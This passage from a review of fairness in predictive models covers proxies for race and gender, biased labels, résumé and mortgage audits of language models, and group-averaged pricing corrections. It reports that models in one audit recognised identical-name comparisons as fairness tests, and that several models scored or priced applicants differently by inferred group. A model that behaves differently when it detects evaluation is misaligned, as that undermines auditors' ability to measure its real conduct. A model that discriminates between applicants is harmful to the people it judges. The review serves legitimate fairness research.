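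The two models were almost equally accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.665 for the blind one and 0.667 for the aware one. A developer who compared only these figures would see no reason to look further. US lenders can't legally use the aware model, and it would also fail the pair test, because applicants with identical finances would pay different rates depending on their race.

### Favoured on price, refused more often

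A model can favour a group by the profit test and still approve fewer of its members. In the version of the loan example where the labels record repayment, low-income Greens repay and low-income Purples don't. The blind model lends to 450 Greens, who all repay, and to 300 Purples, of whom 50 default. If everyone pays the same interest, loans to Purples earn less, so by this test the lender favours them. But the model approves 60% of Purples and 90% of Greens.

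The test also misses the 50 low-income Greens in South who would have repaid, because the lender never gave them a loan. Coots and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A lender could refuse minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass, so their audit covers pricing but not approval.

The study's other limits matter less for the direction of the result. Estimating race from names and addresses tends to blur differences between groups, so the true gaps may be larger. The study covered only one lender, and another lender's features could produce errors of a different size or even in the opposite direction. More fundamentally, default is a relatively objective label, but it may still be unfair because discrimination at work can leave people less able to repay.

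The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects both women and Black borrowers, but deleting the protected attributes here hurt women and helped Black borrowers. We therefore can't infer the direction of the remaining bias from whom the law was meant to help. Coots and colleagues thought price gaps unrelated to risk could amount to disparate impact under the Act, but Regulation B has since dropped the effects test.

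### Better predictions without proxies

Even when a blind model worsens outcomes for minority borrowers, it may not be using proxies for race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models. They distinguish two ways a better model can affect racial groups differently: triangulation, where the model infers an excluded characteristic from the others, and flexibility, where it captures relationships that a simpler model misses.

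A more flexible model can affect groups differently even without inferring anyone's group. Suppose a third of borrowers have low income, a third middle and a third high, and their default rates are 30%, 10% and 5%. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 27.5%, 15% and 2.5%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, which raises the predicted risk for low-income borrowers by 2.5 points and lowers it for middle-income borrowers by 5. A group with many low-income members will tend to be worse off under the flexible model, even if income is the only feature and race plays no part in default.

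Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their simulated credit market, machine learning also increased the differences in interest rates between and within groups. Most of this increase came from the models' greater flexibility, so removing proxies for race and ethnicity would do little to reduce it.

They compared old and new kinds of model, whereas Coots and colleagues compared a blind model with an aware one. Both studies can therefore be right, even though one finds a disadvantage for Black borrowers and the other an advantage.

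### Proxies combined with biased labels

Both lending studies used repayment as the label. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues showed that proxies do more damage when the labels are biased.

The researchers also changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels and then removed the group from the training data. In six of eight comparisons, removing the group entirely produced a smaller gap than keeping it with the biased labels. The largest improvement, 13 points for unmarried people in the Adult census data, was the only one that clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The safer conclusion is therefore that including the group with biased labels did little to help it.

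The result makes sense because a model trained only on married people has to make predictions for unmarried people using what it learned about married people with similar jobs and education. Its training data has no biased labels that would teach it to predict lower for unmarried people.

Deleting a single strong proxy can also help. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most correlated with marital status (probably family relationship) from the Adult data, both group gaps they measured fell sharply. The same step made almost no difference to race gaps in their employment data.

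A developer may not notice that the labels are biased, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require unbiased data, namely how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

The measure rose in most datasets as they added label bias, though only barely in the COMPAS data on reoffending. They advise looking for several possible labels and comparing them. The lender in the loan example could do this by checking whether the applicants it approved repaid, although this would give it no information about those it refused.

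### Deleting the correlated features as well

A developer could go further and delete every feature that correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues tried this on the Adult data in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023). In one version, they removed only gender and marital status. In the other, they also removed age, race and any feature whose correlation with one of these attributes exceeded 0.35. This left six features: education, occupation, type of employer, hours worked, capital gains and capital losses.

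They then trained separate classifiers to predict gender from what remained. The best AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.80. In the second case, however, the best classifier was right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than always answering "male", since 68% of the people in the data are men.

The table shows the effect on seven ordinary models that predict income. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies.

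| Model | Accuracy, first version | Accuracy, fewer features | Gap, first version | Gap, fewer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 81.0% | 73.7% | 5.5 points | 7.0 points |
| decision tree | 81.6% | 80.2% | 7.6 points | 4.9 points |
| support-vector machine | 85.4% | 80.6% | 6.4 points | 3.5 points |
| LightGBM | 86.6% | 83.7% | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 83.8% | 6.4 points | 4.0 points |
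| random forest | 85.3% | 82.7% | 2.2 points | 7.0 points |
| neural network | 84.9% | 81.6% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |

Accuracy fell for all seven models, while the gap narrowed for four and widened for three. Most of the changes in the gap could be due to chance, because the test set contains only about 160 women who earn more than $50,000, which gives each gap a margin of error of several points. Neither version uses gender, so the comparison shows the effect of further deletion, not the effect of deleting gender.

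Cornacchia and colleagues then looked at what a refused person would have to change. For each refused person, a program generated 100 altered profiles that the model would accept, and the gender classifier guessed the gender of each profile. They call it a flip when the classifier puts an altered profile in the other group. In the loan example, a low-income Purple in South could get a loan by moving to North, which is a flip because she would then look Green. She could also get one by having a high income, which isn't a flip because she would still look Purple.

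Women's profiles flipped far more often than men's. For XGBoost, the gap was 70 percentage points with only gender and marital status removed, and 69 points with six features left. For logistic regression, the same cut in features reduced the gap from 67 points to 40, or from 76 to 8 when the altered profiles had to come from real records.

The method is good for finding features worth examining, but a flip doesn't prove discrimination. Suppose a model predicts higher incomes for people who work longer hours, and men in the data work longer hours. Adding hours to a woman's profile then makes it look more like a man's, even if hours worked is a reasonable thing to consider. The flips show that the qualities that raise the model's predictions are more common among men, but someone still has to decide whether those qualities should raise them.

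### Information that a model may not use

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) found that the remaining features revealed much less about gender in data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. Classifiers trained to predict gender from those features reached an AUC of at most 0.65, and the models that predicted default had near-zero gaps between men and women.

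Navya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models have a hidden gender bias, partly because age and marital status contributed differently to the predictions for men and for women. But this could easily happen in a model that treats both alike, because the men and women in the data differ in age and marital status. Their results seem to show proxy capacity without much proxy use, and are a reminder that deleting a protected attribute sometimes leaves little bias to correct.

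In other cases, a lot of information about a withheld attribute survives, and this can happen before anyone has chosen what to predict. Developers often begin by having a program arrange unlabeled records by similarity, for example to sort customers into segments. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested whether withheld attributes would reappear in such an arrangement.

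Bingham and colleagues used a self-organising map, a grid of artificial records called prototypes. Training takes one real record at a time, finds the prototype most like it, and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid slightly closer to the record, so similar people end up near each other. Each person then had three coordinates, two for their position on the grid and a third for their distance from the nearest prototype. Bingham and colleagues compared the third coordinate with the withheld attribute using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree.

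In US census records, the correlation was 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains. In answers from five countries to 22 survey questions about ethics, the correlation with age ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. For five other common methods, the correlation never exceeded 0.44, even when the researchers combined all of a method's coordinates to match the attribute as closely as possible.

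The census result is more telling because the researchers had first removed every column that correlated above 0.3 with the withheld attribute. The strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27. A lender who screened features one by one would probably have considered the remaining columns safe, but the map combined their many weak signals into a strong one.

They also work out how far apart two groups must be. If a coordinate has a correlation of *r* with membership of a group, and the group makes up a share *p* of the population, the groups' averages on that coordinate differ by

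|*r*| / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

standard deviations. For two groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.6 standard deviations. From this they argue that any later use of the map will inherit the dependence on the attribute. Their proof supports a weaker claim, which is that some possible use would treat the groups this differently. A scoring model that ignored the coordinate would not, and they didn't train a model to make decisions about anyone. The practical risk is that a lender could bring age back in by using customer segments as a feature, without anyone noticing.

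### Four public programmes

Some of the best evidence on deletion alone is older and comes from outside lending. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, built models for four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases. Each model picks the cases with the highest predicted risk, so a high score is an advantage. They measured disparity by comparing a protected group with everyone else on recall, the share of cases needing help that the model finds. With no attempt at fairness, recall differed between the groups by 30% to 100%.

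| Programme | Attribute removed | Number of features | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mental health outreach to prevent jail, Kansas | race | 3,465 | somewhat worse |
| housing safety inspections, San Jose | median income | 1,657 | none |
| school crowdfunding, United States | poverty level | 319 | somewhat better |
| preventing school dropout, El Salvador | age relative to grade | 220 | somewhat better |

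Deletion reduced the disparity in two programmes but didn't eliminate it in either, and in El Salvador the model also became moderately less precise. In San Jose, the remaining features included house prices and census data, which probably contained nearly all the information that median income had provided.

Lamba and colleagues conclude that deletion doesn't reliably make a model fairer. The table also suggests a pattern they don't discuss: deletion helped in the two programmes with a few hundred features and failed in the two with more than a thousand. We would expect this if weak proxies add up, but the programmes differ in so many other ways that four cases can't confirm that explanation.

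### Why the direction varies

Most of these apparently inconsistent results follow from how a blind model averages over groups. It gives higher scores than an aware model to the group with the worse record among otherwise similar people, and lower scores to the other group. The better the remaining features predict a person's group, the smaller the shift.

Leaving out race helped Black borrowers at the online lender, because they had a worse repayment record than others with the same features, but leaving out gender hurt women, who had a better record than similar men. In the loan example, deleting the attribute also helps the Purples, 50 of whom gain loans.

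In an outreach programme, the benefit goes to people with high predicted risk, so the same shift takes help away from the group with the worse record. This may have happened in Kansas when Lamba and colleagues removed race, if Black residents were booked into jail more often than white residents with similar histories.

Whether the shift makes a model fairer depends on the labels. If the loan officers were prejudiced, the 50 Purples who gain loans should have received them before, but if the labels accurately record repayment, the lender is making 50 loans that will default.

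## Evidence from language models that read anonymised text

The lenders and agencies in the last section could delete race or sex because their data had a column for it. A résumé has no such column, and an applicant's sex or ethnicity may show in her name, the languages she speaks, a club she joined or the adjectives she uses to describe herself. If the lender in the loan example asked for a letter instead of a form, it could black out the applicant's name and the word "Purple", but a sentence about coaching football in South would remain.

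Employers increasingly give this kind of text to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of writing to generate text. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

An auditor can adapt the pair test to résumés by writing two versions that differ in one cue, usually the name, and comparing the model's answers. Résumé experiments on human employers use the same design. But when names are removed, a model passes a name-swap test automatically, just as a blind model passes the pair test. Auditors of anonymised text therefore have to change other cues, such as languages or hobbies. The test then measures whether the model uses proxies, but a hobby, unlike a name, might be a legitimate reason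 to prefer someone.

### Recovering ethnicity and gender without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much an anonymised résumé reveals in Singapore. They used 100 real job descriptions from 20 occupations, excluding any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a résumé without a name. Each résumé had a few plausible weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that added details could raise its score as well as lower it.

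The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of it for men and five for women in each of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. One version for a Chinese man lists speaking Mandarin, leading the hardware team of a robotics club and building computers. One for a Malay woman lists speaking Malay, belonging to the Red Crescent Youth and looking after younger siblings. Each original résumé had 40 variants with the same qualifications and work history, which made 4,000 variants in total.

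The study covered 18 models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Tan and colleagues tested whether the models could tell the groups apart by asking them to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and scored their guesses using F1. For a group such as Malays, F1 combines precision, the share of résumés labelled Malay that really are Malay, with recall, the share of Malay résumés that the model labels Malay.

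F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. The overall score is the average F1 across the groups, and a perfect score is 1. A model that labelled everyone Chinese would score only 0.10 for ethnicity, because its F1 would be 0.4 for the Chinese group and zero for the other three.

The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. These scores measure how well the models can infer the attributes when instructed to guess from stereotypes, and the models may not make the same inferences while screening applicants.

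Tan and colleagues also removed the cues one type at a time. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Cues in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| all four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

The list of languages alone identifies ethnicity almost perfectly but does not reveal gender. The models infer gender from the other three types of cue, which combine like the weak proxies in the earlier example.

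The experiment can't show that an employer could hide a candidate's ethnicity by deleting the languages, because the researchers always removed languages last and so never tested the other cues without them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) makes this criticism and tests those cues with 620 résumés that all list the same languages. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) still recovered candidates' backgrounds from the remaining prose alone, at an overall rate of 0.757.

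People can read these cues too. Tan and colleagues showed the résumés to 32 working professionals in Singapore, who reached an F1 of 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender once they had seen all four types. Removing only the names therefore hides very little about ethnicity or gender from human readers either, at least when the cues are this obvious.

### Different outcomes for the same qualifications

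Recovering someone's ethnicity shows that a model has proxy capacity. To measure proxy use, Tan and colleagues had the models make hiring decisions in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between the original résumé and a variant with the extra section, or declared a tie. They ran each comparison in both orders, because the order in which candidates are listed often affects a model's choice. In the scoring task, a model rated each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's variants reached the top score for the job.

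Averaged over the 18 models, the best- and worst-treated groups were 6.5 percentage points apart in the direct comparisons and 6.3 points apart in the scoring. Chinese men most often came first. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but Indian and Malay women ranked above Indian and Malay men in the direct comparisons.

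Tan and colleagues also report how far the models were from treating the variants and the original alike. This measure is a poor guide to discrimination, and the gap between groups is more informative. All four ethnic groups won more than half of their comparisons with the original, so the models seem to have rewarded candidates just for having the extra section. In the scoring task, a variant could miss the top score by a single point, and on average the variants reached it only about 30% of the time.

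Asking models for reasons did not reliably make their decisions fairer, and the evidence that it made them less fair is also weak. When the researchers asked for two or three sentences of explanation before each decision, the average gap rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tasks. The gap narrowed for nine models and widened for nine in the direct comparisons, and it narrowed for eight and widened for ten in the scoring, which is about what chance would produce.

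The main difficulty is that the cues were deliberate stereotypes, and some may be relevant to the job. A recruiter hiring an engineer could reasonably prefer a robotics club to henna art. Tan and colleagues reply that the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order whether men, women or neither dominated the occupation. This is a fair answer for ethnicity but a weaker one for gender. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for the balanced occupations but in only four for the female-dominated ones, so the models were probably responding partly to how well the hobbies suited the job.

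A second experiment kept only the languages in the extra section. In all four models tested, which were fairly small, the Chinese version won most often against the original. The gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest win rates ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it isn't conclusive, because about three quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese and an employer might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

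Real résumés seldom contain so many cues pointing to the same group, so Tan and colleagues present the gaps as a measure of how vulnerable the models are to obvious cues, not as an estimate of discrimination in actual hiring.

### Traces from a model that writes résumés

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which is another way group membership can affect the text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, ten for each combination of gender and German or Turkish origin. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each wrote a German résumé for all 1,200 pairs. For each profile, only the name differed in the information given to the models.

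The researchers then anonymised the results by removing names and contact details and replacing gendered job titles with neutral ones. For example, *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict the gender of the deleted name, and tested it on profiles not used in training. Half of the names were male, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

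| Model that wrote the résumés | Correct guesses of gender | Correct guesses of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Most of the information about gender came from a few ordinary words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to write *Fachmann*, and Gemini used *Profi*. The anonymisation rules had merged *Fachmann* and its feminine form *Fachfrau* into one term but left *Fachkraft* separate. Merging all three would probably remove much of the gender signal in GPT-4o mini's text, but a developer would have to know about the pattern first.

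Origin had almost no effect, in sharp contrast to the Singapore results. The difference probably comes from the study design. Tan and colleagues put languages and religious activities into the résumés, whereas Leininger and colleagues changed only the name on otherwise identical profiles.

This study measured only proxy capacity. Nobody used the résumés to make a hiring decision, and Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that being able to infer gender from a résumé is a precondition for bias, not evidence of it. They suggest that applicants who use a language model to write a résumé leave their name out of the request.

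### Name swaps in recent models

Most audits change the name on the résumé instead of removing it, and the results of those published in 2026 conflict on which groups benefit. Gao and colleagues found that the oldest of their 14 models favoured white names and that none of the later ones did. They ran the same test for gender on 13 of the models, with 48,048 résumé pairs per model. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of résumé pairs for which the model gave different answers for the Black and the white name.

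| Model | Released | Racial gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks | Pairs that differ by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | not significant | 5.80 points for women | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points for Black names | 1.85 points for women | 3.8% |
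| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | not significant | not significant | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 points for Black names | 0.67 points for women | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first pushed models towards favouring minorities and then towards neutrality. But the last column shows that changing the name changed GPT-5.4 mini's answer more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's, even though GPT-5.4 mini has no significant gap. The changes went in both directions about equally, but an applicant who loses an interview because of her name has a complaint whichever group she belongs to.

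The audit with the newest models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found the least evidence of discrimination. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which rated, approved or ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

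These results rule out all but very small gaps in the hiring ratings. They are less informative about the rankings of borrowers and patients, where the audit could have missed a gap as large as the one an earlier study reported. The audit also used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the design of an audit can affect its results as much as the names do. Being first on a list of four raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average. This estimate was at least as large as that of any demographic effect on the rankings, but the data can't establish which effect is larger. In another test, some groups of applicants appeared to fare differently when the researchers reworded the instructions. The cause was a mistake in the schedule for assigning names, which had given Black names to weaker applications more often. The difference disappeared when the researchers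 compared the same applications.

Models can also recognise a test. When four identical applications with different names appeared side by side, the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of these cases as tests of fairness or bias. Recognising the test may not explain the equal ranks, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models called it a fairness test 2% of the time and still showed no significant racial gap. An auditor who shows a model obvious pairs may therefore learn very little about how it treats real applicants, whose applications are never identical.

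### Salaries, wording and unstable scores

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a disadvantage for women when they asked language models about salaries instead of interviews. They made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés, one for each gender in six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Every model estimated salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. Telling the models to act as a senior recruiter with fairness training didn't consistently narrow the gap.

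The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues recombined them in 300 résumés. They left out GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired by then. Male wording raised the salary in every model, by 1.0% to 2.9%. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models under the ordinary recruiter instructions. Under the senior recruiter instructions, they had a clear effect only in Llama.

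GPT-4o mini was the only model in the first of these tests with no detectable advantage for men once the wording was equal. This helps reconcile the results with Gao and colleagues' finding that the same model slightly favoured women for interviews. For the other models, the results may disagree because the studies asked different questions, since a model can recommend women for interviews as often as men and still suggest paying them less.

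The direction of the bias can also depend on how realistic the request is. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million résumé summaries to investigate another problem, one that group averages can miss. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma each wrote three factual sentences about a candidate and a fourth assessing the candidate's suitability for the job. The researchers repeated this with eight names for each résumé, a man's and a woman's from each of four racial groups. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the assessment of suitability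 sometimes did. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's.

Two models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the scores for the eight names differed by at least 2 points when Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the scoring model read | Scored by GPT-4o mini | Scored by Gemma |
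|---|---|---|
| the original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| the full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| the fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |

When the scoring model read only the fourth sentence, no group scored consistently lower, so an audit of group averages would find almost nothing wrong. A candidate's name could still raise or lower their score by 2 points. These gains and losses cancel out in the averages, which is also how a group score of zero can hide discriminatory pairs.

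Much of this instability may not be caused by names, however. Nghiem and colleagues also ran every request twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the fourth sentence, that sentence also changed a lot when the name stayed the same. An auditor who swaps names without repeating the original request would count all of these unstable descriptions of candidates as discrimination. Repeating requests also lets an employer find unreliable scores without knowing anyone's race.

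Large differences still appear in particular cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models that focuses on India, reports that the model Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's. A 7-point gap could easily decide who gets an interview. But this is a single example from a comparison of ten groups of names, and large gaps are easier to find when there are so many pairs to choose from.

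### A university in place of race

Researchers have tested language models less in lending than in hiring. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open-weight models from mid-2024 what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Each application gave the person's income, debts, credit score, loan amount and the loan's size relative to the home's value. One version also stated that the applicant was Black or white. Another replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify as Black.

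The table gives the average extra interest for the Black or Howard version in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the share of applicants whose two versions received different rates.

| Model | Extra interest, race stated | Applicants affected | Extra interest, university stated | Applicants affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
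| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

Replacing race with a university reduced the average gap in all five models but didn't eliminate it in any. On the average loan of $285,000, 12 basis points is about $340 in first-year interest. Three of the five gaps exceed the 6.5-basis-point gap that an earlier study found between Black and white borrowers in real mortgages, after adjusting for similar financial details.

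For Command R, the replacement halved the average gap but increased the share of applicants with different rates in the pair test on universities from 35% to 51%. A lender who looked only at the average would think that deleting race had helped and would miss that more people were affected.

The results also depended on how much financial detail the prompt included. When it gave only a credit score and a stated race, Command R's interest rates averaged 97 basis points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. With the full application, the rates were higher for Black applicants. A test with a short prompt can therefore be wrong about which group is charged more, as well as by how much.

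The two universities differ in more than their students' race. Nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and a model might associate the two names with different earnings or attitudes to debt. Cook and Kazinnik found that naming a university activated the same layers inside the networks as stating a race, which supports their view that the models were inferring race. Repeating the experiment with several other pairs of universities would be more convincing.

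The models in this experiment are also about two years older than the newest ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, which showed no significant racial gap in lending. But their audit changed applicants' names and asked for ratings, approvals and rankings, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would charge a Howard graduate more.

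## Corrections that use the attribute instead of deleting it

A developer who deletes the protected attribute can no longer separate its effect from the effects of other features. The alternative is to keep the attribute in the training data, measure its effect and remove that effect from the predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method for this and illustrated it with data from a US programme that assigns services to unemployed workers. They found that the method can remove proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a ban on contentious variables, such as postcodes, would lose.

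### Averaging over the groups

The developer first trains an aware model. To score an applicant, the program calculates what the aware model would predict for a member of each group with the same features, then averages the results:

score(*x*) = Σ E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] P(*a*)

Here P(*a*) is group *a*'s share of the whole population. The blind model in effect replaces it with P(*a* | *x*), the group's share among people with features *x*. Because the weights P(*a*) are the same for every applicant, a feature can't change the score by revealing someone's group. The applicant's own group isn't an input either, so there are no discriminatory pairs.

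The aware model gives low-income Greens a score of 1 and low-income Purples a score of 0. Each group makes up half of the applicants in the loan file, so averaging the two scores gives every low-income applicant 0.5, whichever district they live in. The blind model gave them 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South. Over the whole file, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 18 points to zero.

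A gap would remain if incomes differed by group. Suppose 90% of Greens and 60% of Purples have high income, and the officers decide as before. High-income applicants score 1 and low-income applicants score 0.5, so Greens average 0.95 and Purples 0.80. Averaging removes the officers' preference for Greens but leaves the 0.15 gap that comes from the difference in income.

All 500 low-income applicants in the original file now have the same score, so a lender with money for 750 loans would have to choose 250 of them by lottery. If the labels record repayment, about 125 of those 250 would default, compared with 50 under the blind model. If the labels are the officers' prejudiced decisions, the lender can't infer anything about defaults from the lower match with the labels.

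Deleting the proxy as well would give the same scores here, because district has no effect of its own. If district did affect repayment, the two corrections would give different scores. Suppose that among low-income applicants, 20% of Purples in South repay, living in North raises the repayment rate by 20 percentage points, and being Green raises it by 40.

| Model | Score in North | Score in South | Gap between group averages |
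|---|---|---|---|
| aware | 80% Green, 40% Purple | 60% Green, 20% Purple | 52 points |
| blind | 72% | 28% | 26 points |
| averaged over groups | 60% | 40% | 12 points |
| group and district deleted | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The blind model scores North 44 points above South, although district itself accounts for only 20. Averaging keeps those 20 points and drops the rest. Deleting district removes the gap but loses useful information about repayment.

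Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the method to predicting whether defendants will miss a court date. In their invented example, half of the defendants are Black, and 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record. An aware regression predicts an average risk of 80% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants. Deleting race would give 68% and 32%, by the earlier formula for the blind gap. Averaging gives 64% and 37%.

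Yang and Dobbie also propose fitting the model to white defendants only and applying it to everyone, which gives 53% and 20%. This version understates the overall risk, since half of the defendants in the example miss court. They report that, in data from New York City, both versions substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

The 27-point gap that remains after averaging comes from criminal records. If the police arrest Black people more readily, discrimination causes part of that gap too, and averaging does not remove that part. Pope and Sydnor sort features into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious. Yang and Dobbie instead treat all features correlated with race the same way, because people disagree about which features are acceptable.

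*Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) allows any fixed weights and calls the rule "mistaken identity", because the decision-maker has to act as if everyone belonged to the same blended group. Zhu proves that in a model of statistical discrimination, the rule benefits the disadvantaged group in every unfair equilibrium, and that the only steady states under the rule are fair. The rule is therefore a possible solution to the trap Coate and Loury described, where workers train less because employers discount their signals. With fixed weights, the same signal gets the same score in either group.

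Averaging requires a good estimate for each group at every combination of features. If all Greens lived in North and all Purples in South, the file would contain no Greens in South, so the aware model's prediction for such a person would be little more than a guess. The method therefore becomes less reliable as proxies get stronger.

### Insurance prices

Insurers face the same problem with premiums. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the aware prediction the best-estimate price, the blind one the unawareness price and the averaged one the discrimination-free price. The last two are equal if group adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes, but they can differ in practice. In one motor insurance portfolio, standard pricing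 models would charge young members of an ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no effect on prices, according to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*.

The insurer also has to choose the weights, which *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats separately and calls the pricing distribution. Using each group's share of the population as its weight can produce the wrong total. In the example with unequal incomes, the averaged scores then have a mean of 87.5%, although the officers approve only 80% of the applicants. A similar error would make an insurer collect too much or too little in premiums. Weights of 20% for Green and 80% for Purple correct the mean but widen the gap between the groups from 15 points to 24.

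*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares these prices with prices blended another way. In its simulation, where men are the riskier group, the new premium approaches the best-estimate price for men as a policyholder's risk rises, and then exceeds it. A high-risk customer of either sex could therefore pay more than an aware model would charge a man.

### Adjusting a proxy

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* offers lenders an alternative to deleting proxies. For example, length of credit history helps to predict repayment but can reveal an applicant's age, so a lender might cap it at some number of years. Sharma's program learns a more general adjustment:

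adjusted value = original value + *g*(other features)

Training looks for a function *g* that lowers the highest share of group members in any region of the feature, with a penalty for large adjustments. The program needs each person's group during training but not when it scores a new applicant.

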